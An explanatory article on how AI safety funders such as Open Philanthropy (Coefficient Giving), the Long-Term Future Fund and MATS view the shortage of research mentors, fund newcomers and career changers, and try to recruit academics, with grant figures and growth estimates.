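# What funders say about mentorship capacity and recruiting academics in AI safety

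## Why do funders say that a shortage of mentors limits the growth of AI safety?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. A funder who wants more of it can train newcomers, mostly students and people early in their careers, or try to recruit established researchers, often professors, who are known for other work. Four funders have approached this choice differently.

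Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The far smaller Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was part of EA Funds, which distributes donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The LTFF made mostly small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until its managers announced its closure in 2026. The US National Science Foundation is a federal agency that funds research at American universities. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropy founded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

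The argument about mentors comes from people at the first two funders, mostly in question-and-answer threads on the EA Forum, an online discussion site for effective altruists. They often spoke only for themselves, so the argument is more a working belief among grantmakers than an official position.

### Why research needs supervisors

The argument starts with how people learn to do research. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher and in December 2020 one of the LTFF's five volunteer managers, had only seen people learn it through some kind of apprenticeship, such as a doctorate, a residency programme or a place on a team with more experienced colleagues. A textbook can explain how to train a neural network, but it's much harder to write down how to tell which of ten possible experiments deserves the next three months, or when to give up on one. People in the field call this judgement research taste.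 MATS Research, part of a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and its report describes taste as perhaps the most essential of the missing skills and the hardest to cultivate.

In another forum comment, Gleave described two demands particular to safety work. Researchers often have to turn a messy intuition into a formal problem before they can start, and they have to be their own harshest critics, which machine learning as a field doesn't much encourage. They would probably learn to do both faster if an experienced colleague criticized their drafts in detail.

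But this ties the number of learners to the number of mentors, each of whom has limited time. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, by Chris Leong, describes one attempt to help a mentor take on more people. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted to mentor more people than he could manage alone, so a Stanford group called SERI took over the interviews and logistics. Hubinger began with 14 participants and talked to each for half an hour a week. In the second stage he halved the group and gave each person an hour, so the conversations took seven hours a week in both stages.

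The field also cannot produce new mentors quickly. In *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS estimate that most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. The research phase of the MATS programme lasted ten weeks, so MATS looked for applicants who were already about 90 per cent of the way to that level.

### Gleave's estimate

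Comparing the LTFF with a sister fund for animal welfare, Gleave thought that most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year while still mentoring people adequately. Interest in the long-term future had grown rapidly over the previous decade, and organisations had limited capacity to absorb the people it attracted. A larger pool of applicants would let them choose better people, but it wouldn't necessarily lead them to hire more.

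Over six years, 100 staff would grow to about 177 at the low end of that range (10 per cent a year, compounded) and to about 483 at the high end (30 per cent).

A commenter in the thread suggested building organisations that rely more on engineering or marketing than on experienced researchers, since these could grow faster and might absorb $10 million to $100 million a year. Gleave agreed that growth rates vary a lot between fields but thought new research fields were especially hard to expand. Organisations could free up senior staff, for instance by having peers advise one another, but Gleave doubted that this would more than double the growth rate. Even on Gleave's figures, better use of senior people's time would be worth a good deal of money, because growth compounds. The same 100 staff would reach about 299 in six years at 20 per cent annual growth, and about 1,678 at 60 per cent.

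Gleave preferred to ease the shortage by bringing in people who could already do research. Most organisations that had scaled up successfully had drawn on existing talent; a tech start-up doesn't teach each new hire to program from scratch. But researchers tend to follow their own interests, and it can be surprisingly hard to change what they work on. The best method Gleave knew was to do good technical work showing that the problems exist and that people can make progress on them, then explain it clearly. Funders could help a bit by making sure that the people doing such work had enough money. Better publicity, like that of DeepMind and OpenAI, might also help, although many academics disliked those companies' self-promotion and a clumsy campaign could backfire.

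Gleave thought the most promising option for most additional junior people was an ordinary doctorate, in which they could work on any AI topic with a good supervisor and then move to a safety organisation after graduating. This route might exceed the 10 to 30 per cent figure because it uses supervisors from the rest of AI, but students would take three to five years to become available. A student who started when Gleave wrote would have finished between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025.

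Gleave also forecast that if organisations kept growing at 10 to 30 per cent, their growth would eventually outstrip growth in the supply of people, probably within three to seven years (between December 2023 and December 2027). Until then, LTFF grants to individuals could partly bridge the gap.

### What has happened since

In October 2023, someone asked Open Philanthropy whether AI safety was short of senior people but already had enough juniors. Ajeya Cotra, who led the funder's technical AI safety work, replied in a public question session, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues' *AMA* (2023), that the shortage of people who could mentor junior researchers was more severe, though the field could use more strong researchers at every level. Cotra also explained that professors usually have their own salaries covered but must find money for each new student, and that not all of them take on as many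 as they could manage. Some mentoring capacity in universities therefore goes unused for lack of fairly ordinary funding.

By late 2025, only the first half of Gleave's forecast looked right. Ryan Kidd, who helps to lead MATS, reports in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that its fellowship applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers actually deployed was growing only 1.25-fold. That 25 per cent growth is within Gleave's range, but it is nowhere near overtaking the 80 per cent growth in applications.

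These numbers are uncertain. Kidd describes the post as hot takes with less substantiation than ideal, and runs the kind of programme that would benefit if funders believed it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports a much steeper rise in MATS applications, roughly twentyfold in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. The two figures may cover different periods. Applications are also a poor measure of talent, particularly now that AI can write them. Still, either growth figure would need a very large correction to fall below 30 per cent.

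The MATS interviews of late 2025 support this view. Even where money was available, each senior researcher could supervise only a limited number of juniors before quality fell, so organisations looked for people who needed almost no supervision. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues because a hiring mistake would have been too damaging. The MATS report is a synthesis of impressions, and it notes that some larger organisations had room to take on more people but were prevented by internal headcount rules.

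Other evidence suggests that a shortage of mentors only partly explains what limits the field's growth. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next* (2026) draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. It reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post, but it also describes positions that stay empty for months and employers who would rather leave a post unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The professionals had about 15 years of experience on average, so they might need time to learn the field but would hardly need training in basic work skills. A shortage of research supervisors is a weak explanation for turning them away from operations or communications jobs.

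Some organisations are growing faster than Gleave expected. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Even spread over all three years, that would be growth of about 44 per cent a year. Gleave was describing most organisations, so one well-funded exception doesn't refute his estimate, but it does make 30 per cent look less like a fixed limit. The forecast has a year left, and so far the supply of willing newcomers has not slowed enough for it to come true.

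### The case for doing without mentors

The same Long-Term Future Fund thread contains a more basic disagreement. A commenter argued that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence of whether the applicant could have done well. Asya Bergal, another of the fund's managers, agreed and gave this as one reason for being excited about funding independent work.

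Gleave largely agreed about the competition, and was happy for the fund to support people who seemed likely to reach the hiring bar within a few years. But Gleave was reluctant to see a large fraction of the field working alone for long, because organisations offer structure and mentoring that are hard to get elsewhere. If organisations were growing too slowly, Gleave would rather help them grow faster. Flourishing communities of independent researchers might change this assessment, and Gleave would be glad to be "proven wrong".

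The commenter replied that the founders of the first AI safety organisations were already proof, since they had no AI safety mentors and never had as much support as independent researchers had in 2020. The commenter saw an organisation as just a formalised collaboration between independent researchers, and thought that looser networks built on personal connections could grow more flexibly than employers.

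This is a fair point, but it is limited evidence because the founders are people who succeeded without a mentor. Nobody in the thread counted those who tried and gave up, and a funder choosing among hundreds of applicants needs that number. The founders' example also shows only that people can manage without a mentor in AI safety, since they may well have had someone else to teach them research.

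The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Gleave's doctoral route depends on supervisors, but they need not know anything about safety. The commenter regarded a student doing safety research in an ordinary doctoral programme as a sort of independent researcher, while Gleave would have seen much the same student as someone getting good mentorship. They disagreed mainly about people with neither a supervisor nor colleagues, and Bergal was more willing than Gleave to take a risk on them.

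Later careers often mix the two. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal describes how Marius Hobbhahn began safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant, joined MATS in early 2023, and then founded Apollo Research to test AI models for deception. Hobbhahn had already studied for a doctorate in machine learning, so his case doesn't show what a complete beginner can do alone.

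### Project leaders and grantmakers

When funders complained of a shortage of people in 2026, they often meant people other than mentors. Bergal, by then at Coefficient Giving, works on a team that funds programmes for bringing talent into the field. The team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Bergal argues that many of the people research and policy organisations are now hiring could do more good by founding such a programme or helping to set its strategy. This work calls for someone enterprising who is good with people and can run operations. Those qualities don't necessarily go with the ability to supervise research or judge an experiment.

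Research organisations have a similar need as they grow. yams and colleagues found in 2024 that those approaching 20 staff badly wanted people to manage colleagues and projects, and did not require them to have research vision. Kidd names founders and training programmes as the main constraints on the field. Kidd's figures show applications to *mentor* at MATS growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from fellows. Not all of these applicants will be good mentors, but the growth suggests that the field has at least some spare supervisors. Coefficient Giving likewise wrote in September 2026 that it saw more promising projects than people to work on them, and launched Project Tailwind to find and fund would-be founders.

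Funders also describe their own staff's time as a limit. In October 2023, Cotra wrote in an Open Philanthropy hiring post that the funder had recommended about $25 million in technical AI safety grants in 2022 and a similar amount so far in 2023. Cotra thought this could readily double or more with more staff. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking, said in a question session with Cotra and colleagues that the whole governance team was overbooked and constantly turning down opportunities.

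Funding has grown greatly since then. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. (These totals cover more kinds of work than Cotra's $25 million, so they aren't directly comparable.) The funder increased its giving partly by simplifying its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The funder still named staff time as the main limit on its impact.

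A nearly sixfold rise in spending over two years doesn't show that the mentor shortage has ended, because spending can grow without adding people. Coefficient Giving encouraged the organisations it supports to spend more on computing power and higher salaries, neither of which requires anyone to supervise an extra newcomer.

In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a departing LTFF manager, writing personally, doubted that "evaluator hours" were the largest bottleneck in giving away billions of dollars well. The manager thought the ability to notice important considerations that others had underrated, and then act on them, was scarcer. In the manager's view, full-time grantmakers are poorly placed to develop this ability because they spend so little time building organisations or doing technical work, and few have deep knowledge of any area without many years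 of earlier experience.

The two funders may both be right about their own situations. Coefficient Giving has a billion dollars a year to give away and needs enough people to do it, while the LTFF specialised in small, unusual, early-stage projects, where good judgment matters more. But the LTFF got that judgment by relying on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations and only a little on grants, and many of them could be supervising newcomers.

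## What do funders pay for when they support newcomers and career changers?

Many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals were career transition grants, which let the recipient study, retrain or look for work in a new field. Others paid for one-off projects. In November 2020, all but one of the fund's grants went to individuals, and someone asked why in its question session the next month.

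### Why the LTFF paid individuals

Gleave wanted to fund individuals partly to support them until organisations could hire more people. Some recipients might even found an organisation. Gleave expected the share of grants going to individuals to fall eventually.

The grants also helped with hiring. A candidate who might turn out to be excellent or hopeless is risky to hire, because firing people damages morale and a trial period takes up a lot of a supervisor's time. If a funder pays that candidate to work alone for a while, the employer can look at the results instead. Gleave called this derisking the candidate. The funder pays for the trial, which saves mentors' scarce time. Some trials will fail, so the fund set a higher bar for a second grant than for a first.

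Oliver Habryka, a fellow manager who ran the online forum LessWrong, said other funders left a gap. Open Philanthropy very rarely made grants below about $300,000, and many donors avoided funding individuals because such gifts often weren't tax-deductible. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that housed EA Funds, had set up a way to make gifts to individuals deductible. The LTFF was also too small to do much else, since funding three organisations at $500,000 a year each would have used almost its whole budget.

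But Habryka also liked independent research for its own sake. He wanted many people exploring many directions on questions about the long-term future, and thought that online forums let them contribute without an organisation around them. Academic funders often support researchers in a similar way. Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant before paying for long-term independent work. The two could therefore approve the same grant and disagree years later about whether it had worked, because Habryka might count a researcher still working alone as a success, while Gleave might see someone who had yet to move into an organisation.

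### Rapid growth under Bergal

Bergal became the fund's chair in February 2021 and let people apply at any time instead of in three rounds a year. The fund soon made almost eight times as many grants, according to Bergal's figures.

| | 2020 | March 2022 to March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 211 | 878 |
| Grants | 34 | 263 |
| Total awarded | about $1.3 million | about $9.1 million |
| Grants per 100 applications | 16 | 30 |
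| Average grant | about $38,000 | about $35,000 |

Applications only quadrupled. The rest of the increase in grants came from the fund approving applications nearly twice as often; at the 2020 rate, 878 applications would have led to about 141 grants. The applications may well have improved, and Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had fallen, but this is hard for anyone else to check. In 2020 the managers thought detailed evaluation of so many small grants wouldn't be worthwhile, and under Bergal the fund stopped requiring a public report on every grant. Bergal defended dropping the requirement as worthwhile overall, because it left more time for grantmaking and attracted some applicants who wanted privacy.

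Bergal's own criticisms, on stepping down in 2023, were mostly about how the fund treated applicants. Managers generally worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week on top of their main jobs, so their hours were unreliable. The median response time was 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, and the average over the fund's whole history was 54 days. Bergal, who had to assign applications, track deadlines and check other people's decisions, became a bottleneck and accepted a fair share of the blame. The collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to the field, then brought more applications and made each decision harder. Bergal also regretted that managers had largely stopped discussing grants with one another. Another former manager, replying to Bergal, disliked that the money moved mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

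The delays continued. Linchuan Zhang (2023) said in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that the median wait was about a month and the average about two, and admitted that this was very bad. A questioner pointed out that the fund's website still promised a reply within eight weeks. Someone who has to decide whether to leave a job may be unable to wait that long, even if an organisation with reserves could.

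Open Philanthropy couldn't easily have taken over the work, and most of the gap Habryka had described remained. One LTFF manager in the same thread estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff, while Open Philanthropy's community-building team made 350 to 450, usually much larger, with seven or eight staff. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker put the overlap between the LTFF's stronger applicants and applicants to Open Philanthropy's programmes at only about 10 per cent.

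### Open Philanthropy's career grants

Open Philanthropy had one programme for individuals, which was already running in 2020. Cecil Abungu, who had worked on constitutional law, received a grant early that year to spend a year moving into AI governance research. The programme was first called early-career funding, but Open Philanthropy later renamed it and explicitly opened it to people later in their careers.

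Under the current rules in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, people in any country and at any career stage can apply for funding for a degree, an unpaid internship, a postdoctoral post, a professional certificate, independent study or a period of career exploration. Applicants must want a career that could reduce global catastrophic risks or otherwise improve the long-term future, and the funder is especially interested in AI and biological risks.

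The nine sample applicants show that the programme makes little distinction between junior and senior people. They include a final-year undergraduate who wants a further degree in machine learning, a former senior engineer at an AI company, an experienced management consultant, and a professor who wants a one-year sabbatical to explore ways of contributing to AI safety. The professor is an established researcher, but the grant would pay for time to find out where they might be useful, much as the consultant's would.

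Six of the nine would direct their own work for between three months and a year. Two want to take degrees, with supervision from a university, and one wants an internship. The programme can therefore expand without taking much time from AI safety mentors, at least until its recipients start applying for jobs.

Candidates write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each (the limit used to be 500) and add a budget, a CV and any academic transcripts. They have to explain how the activity will lead to a particular career and how that career could do good. The funder prefers people who have already thought hard about catastrophic risk, but accepts that their plans may not work out. It has no quota and tries to answer within six weeks.

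Coefficient Giving also asks whether its money would make a difference, and may reject a promising candidate who can get equivalent support elsewhere. A doctoral scholarship that comes with heavy teaching duties or restricts the choice of research topic doesn't necessarily count as equivalent. This sensible test covers only funding, though. Someone who can't afford a particular master's degree might still find another way into AI safety.

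In May 2026 the funder began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks, while keeping the final decision for itself. BlueDot started in 2022 by offering AI safety courses and now makes its own career transition grants. Some applicants may already have taken its courses. Alexandra Souly, a recipient featured by Coefficient Giving, took one before deciding to leave a software job at Microsoft.

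### The money behind MATS

Coefficient Giving also pays organisations to train newcomers, and MATS is among the biggest grantees of Bergal's team there. Alexander Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the relationship began with a $250,000 grant in 2019, when the future MATS was a side project of some Stanford students. MATS ran its first cohort with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff.

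Grants to MATS have grown a lot. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research* records two grants totalling $3,382,029 in June 2024 to support two cohorts. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* reproduces the text of a May 2025 award of $23,648,000 over two years for general support. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists a payment of $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving that July, which looks like the first of two instalments because it is $20 less than half the award.

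MATS relies heavily on Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. They gave about $20 million of the $20.9 million in cash donations that MATS lists for 2025.

Berger presents MATS as an early bet that paid off. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. (Berger also discloses that his wife joined its staff in December 2025.)

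### What the successes can show

MATS rejects at least 93% of applicants, so its alumni would probably be impressive even if it taught them nothing. It picks people with research skills and an interest in AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. To measure the training's effect, a funder would need to know what similar people did without it.

Alumni surveys may not represent everyone who took part in a programme. When MATS surveyed its first four cohorts in 2024, 72 people replied, 46 per cent of those eligible. Of those 72, 78 per cent were doing alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The share among all eligible alumni could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the 84 or so who didn't reply were doing such work, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were. The 78 per cent includes the 29 per cent of respondents who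 were doing research independently. One respondent had applied for safety jobs for years and now found living on short-term grants too stressful.

Funders may be able to make a better comparison by following up the applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would tell them more than another survey of those who got one. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions, counts about 2,200 applicants, 120 offers and 63 further people on a waiting list for the summer 2026 cohort. In earlier cohorts, application data explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff were probably quite alike.

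A benefit to fellows might add less to the field than it seems. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills make someone more useful, but a better CV or reference may only help them beat another capable applicant to a job. It could also help an employer choose well.

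The career programme's success stories have the same problem. Coefficient Giving describes four recipients. Three went on to the UK AI Security Institute, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Abungu began a doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. The funder selected these people first for grants and then for publicity. Without the total number of recipients, readers cannot tell whether these four are typical.

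The stories contain some evidence about what would have happened without the funding. Bryce Cai, who now works at SecureBio, thinks the move would have come several months later. Bergal quotes a Coefficient Giving grantmaker as saying that an earlier career grant and a fellowship helped the person become useful much faster, though the person would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway. Abungu would probably have had to take other work to pay for the doctorate. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that personal grants had removed his worries about money and career stability, and that having someone bet on him was motivating.

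MATS makes a similar claim about itself. Kidd has written that it emphasises "acceleration over conversion", since researchers take a long time to train and many drop out. The difference affects the value of a grant. Suppose that 80 fellows end up in the field. The programme has added 40 years of work if all of them would otherwise have arrived six months later, but 40 careers if half would never have come.

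In 2023 Bergal's team surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60 per cent named a programme the team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent. Bergal warns that some respondents came through the organisations being studied, and that people may have thought of those organisations because their funder was running the survey. The survey also left out people who had attended a university group and then moved on to something else, unless they still seemed likely to work on these risks.

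### The end of the LTFF

By the time the LTFF's managers decided to close it in 2026, the fund had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. The departing lead wrote in EA Funds' closing announcement that few others had funded AI safety when the LTFF began, but that several now had large programmes, including some for career transition grants. The managers also had other work they thought more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together.

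A third reason was legal trouble. Grants to individuals, companies and work close to policy took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for CEA, and the lead had begun to avoid some of these grants. In 2020, Habryka had argued for making grants to individuals partly because CEA was able to handle them.

About $2.8 million of the remaining money was for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million was for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head and usually makes grants below $150,000. Larger funders still have little reason to make grants that small. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, nearly as much as the LTFF gave away in its lifetime.

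The new fund's priorities differ from the LTFF's in 2020. EA Funds expects a great deal of money from people who got rich from AI, and wants to build the field's "absorptive capacity", its ability to put that money to use. It thinks the field already has plenty of fellowships, courses and retraining grants, but too few organisations to hire the people who come out of them. The fund will still support individuals, but it hopes above all that small early grants, sometimes as little as $25,000, will persuade more people to start something.

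This is close to Gleave's old preference for helping organisations grow, but the two differ on doctorates. EA Funds worries that applicants who can't get money quickly will settle for a safer option such as a PhD, which Gleave had considered the best route for most junior people.

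## How have Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund tried to draw in academics?

Gleave's preferred route for newcomers, an ordinary doctorate, depends on professors who are willing to supervise it. In spring 2021 the LTFF helped one such professor, David Krueger, set up a lab. Krueger was an AI safety researcher whom the University of Cambridge had just hired, and the fund awarded him up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing equipment. The LTFF thought another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, would probably want to back Krueger too, and arranged to get back the first $120,000 of whatever that donor gave him. This could reduce the LTFF's own contribution to as little as $80,000.

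### Why the LTFF backed a new lab

Gleave explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, *May 2021* (2021). The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley was then the only academic lab with a critical mass of people working on technical safety. Many doctoral students who cared about safety ended up in labs that worked on other topics. Gleave had advised applicants to put the quality of a programme ahead of the freedom to choose an important topic, and hoped that with more safety labs they would not have to choose between the two. Graduates of such a lab might also save six months to a year that they would otherwise spend reading the literature and clarifying their ideas.

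A new lab adds mentors because supervising students is part of a professor's job. A professor who takes on two students a year, each for four years, has eight at a time once the lab is full. Older students help newer ones, and some graduates later supervise their own students. The university usually pays the professor's salary, so a funder can get a lot of supervision for its money. In the same round, the LTFF awarded one doctoral student, who was ineligible for most British scholarships, $250,000, which was more than Krueger's lab received.

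Gleave thought the grant's largest benefit might be drawing in people with no connection to effective altruism, though this was less certain than some of the other benefits. Effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people working on AI safety, so the field was missing a much bigger pool of AI researchers outside the movement. A university lab could recruit students who were interested in safety but knew little about it, and could shift the thinking of more senior researchers. Krueger was already interested in safety and had co-written several research agendas on it, so the grant would draw in established academics only if people around him came to share his interests.

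Gleave was selective about which labs to fund. Most of the best academic AI research happened at the top 20 or so universities, and Gleave expected labs elsewhere to attract much weaker doctoral applicants and have less influence. This standard is reasonable, but a funder who follows it has to wait for one of these universities to hire someone suitable.

Mentorship might also stop being a major bottleneck, which would make the lab less influential than the fund hoped. More senior safety researchers were graduating, many of them wanted faculty jobs, and Gleave had the impression that growth in the number of doctoral candidates was beginning to slow. Gleave thought the short-term effects alone just about justified the grant. According to Kidd's figures from late 2025, applications to MATS were still growing 1.8-fold a year, which suggests that a shortage of students was not the problem.

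### Buying professors' time

In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 question session, Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, suggested other ways to support academics, including research assistants, extra money for poorly paid academics, and teaching buy-outs. In a buy-out, a grant pays for someone else to teach a professor's courses so that the professor can do more research. Vollmer thought many academics could get one but "aren't even considering it".

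He was talking about "longtermist academics", who already cared about the long-term future. A buy-out gives them more time for work they want to do, but it gives a professor with no interest in AI safety little reason to start working on it. A buy-out could still add some mentoring capacity, because a professor who isn't lecturing has more time for students.

The LTFF made some grants along these lines, including two in its spring 2021 round: $6,917 for an assistant to two researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and $48,000 for research engineers at CHAI. It also topped up some doctoral students' stipends. Gleave estimated that an extra $20,000 a year would buy two to eight more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. Gleave would have been very excited to pay $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, but inclined not to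 pay $200.

Another grant in that round tested the idea that people with research training need less supervision. Adam Shimi, who had finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020, received $60,000 for a year of independent work on AI safety. Gleave was usually wary of such grants but thought Shimi's research experience would help him make progress with limited oversight. Evan Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week. That is at least as much time as Hubinger gave each participant in the second stage of the Stanford scheme, so the grant did not clearly save mentor time, though Shimi may have made more progress with each hour.

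### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy had the money to approach many more academics. It had already reached professors indirectly by giving $5 million to the National Science Foundation, and in February 2025 it appealed to them directly through its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a public call for research on technical AI safety. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough.

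The request for proposals (RFP) covered 21 research areas in five clusters:

- adversarial machine learning
- sophisticated misbehaviour in large language models
- model transparency
- trust from first principles
- alternative approaches to reducing AI risks

Open Philanthropy listed research areas, marked its favourites and warned that it would set a high bar in a few others. It admitted that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and wasn't meant to identify the most important research objectively. A professor with a useful speciality that the evaluators didn't know might therefore have struggled to find a suitable area on the list.

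Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which Open Philanthropy expected to answer within two weeks. It then invited promising applicants to send a full proposal with their research plans, timeline and budget. For a small grant, the proposal and a short video call would probably be enough, while larger grants needed more discussion. Open Philanthropy aimed to decide within about two months of receiving the proposal.

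Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. They could pay for computing, for a single project lasting six months to two years, or for a research organisation. Academics could also ask for a start-up package for a new lab, even if they were still looking for a faculty job. This opened the kind of support Krueger had received to anyone with a convincing application.

Open Philanthropy encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. It said it had seen many researchers switch into safety over the previous few years and produce impactful work, but it gave no names or numbers. A funder is also likely to hear more from people who switched and stayed than from those who looked into AI safety and returned to their old subject.

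Open Philanthropy also kept the bar for a first application low to gauge demand for funding. In announcing the RFP on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy (2025) described it as partly an experiment for that purpose. A curious professor could write 300 words with little effort, so a large response would have shown wide interest but not how many people were ready to change their research.

### What followed

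Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024. When it advertised for more grantmakers in late 2025, Open Philanthropy (2025) expected that year's total to exceed $130 million. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a fellowship with the team, gives the final figure as more than $150 million. Cotra had reported about $25 million for 2022, so most of the growth since then came in 2025.

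The RFP explains only part of the $110 million increase. If the planned $40 million all went out in 2025, and none of it would have been spent otherwise, it would account for about 36 per cent of the increase. The share could be higher, since Open Philanthropy was willing to exceed its budget. The RFP was also open to non-profits and new organisations, so this money didn't necessarily go to academics.

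Some of the funder's grants to academics look more like support for new mentors than recruitment from other fields. The ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* reports a $1 million grant to Andriushchenko, who completed a doctorate in machine learning in 2024. He joined the institute in Tübingen, Germany, in September 2025 and is building a group focused on AI safety and alignment. Like Krueger, he is a new group leader who has already chosen to work on AI safety.

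The award described in the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) is closer to the RFP's invitation to experienced researchers. Poupart, at Waterloo, and Ganapathi, at Carleton University, lead a team that received $412,500 over two years to make AI systems safer and stronger. About $206,000 a year is modest for a research team, and the professors can presumably take it without giving up their other work. The grant is therefore easier to accept, but accepting it is a weaker sign of a career change.

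Open Philanthropy also lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing power different problems require. A grant like this lets specialists contribute using what they already know, so it may avoid part of the difficulty Gleave described in persuading researchers to change topics.

A grant to a professor in this period may not have come through the RFP, because the team also handles unsolicited proposals and its staff approach researchers directly to pitch them on neglected work. Some of these projects will take a while to assess. Poupart and Ganapathi's two-year project runs until about the end of 2027, and the better test of recruitment is whether professors still work on safety after the funding ends. In 2021, while worrying about what a doctoral student might work on, Gleave noted that a research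 direction can be "sticky". If this is also true of professors, they will be hard to recruit but fairly likely to stay.

### Jacob Tsimerman and the mathematicians

In 2026 Coefficient Giving paid a famous academic to help recruit others. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal that July and announced at a press conference afterwards that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize* reports that he was leaving the university, but *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI* (Cohen, 2026) describes the move as a leave of absence.

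Tsimerman didn't need a funder to interest him in the subject. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes how his concern grew over a decade, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all of humanity. According to Cohen, he was also turning away graduate students who had no interest in AI, because he no longer knew what would become of mathematics. This kind of influence over newcomers makes professors attractive to funders. Tsimerman could steer his students towards AI without anyone building a training programme.

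In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded and where he is scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full semester begins in January 2027. The institute is independent of any university or company but will hold seminars and form working groups, much as a mathematics department does. To get ideas out quickly, it plans to bypass peer review when necessary and publish in lecture notes and blogs.

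Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after the first conversation. Under the 2025 RFP, an applicant could have waited longer than that for a reply to a 300-word note, and the usual maximum grant was half that amount. This suggests that the funder will move very fast for a senior person it trusts. Reputation probably counted for a lot, because 12 days is not long to investigate a new institution.

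The cost per visitor depends on how many semesters the $10 million funds. One semester with 30 people would cost about $333,000 each, while four such semesters would bring that down to about $83,000. Either could be good or poor value, depending on how many of the visitors permanently change their research.

Hemmadi describes the visitors as learning from the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models, so the institute will probably take up some experts' time at first, even if mathematicians need much less help than beginners. It could add to mentoring capacity later if the visitors return to their universities and supervise students on safety problems.

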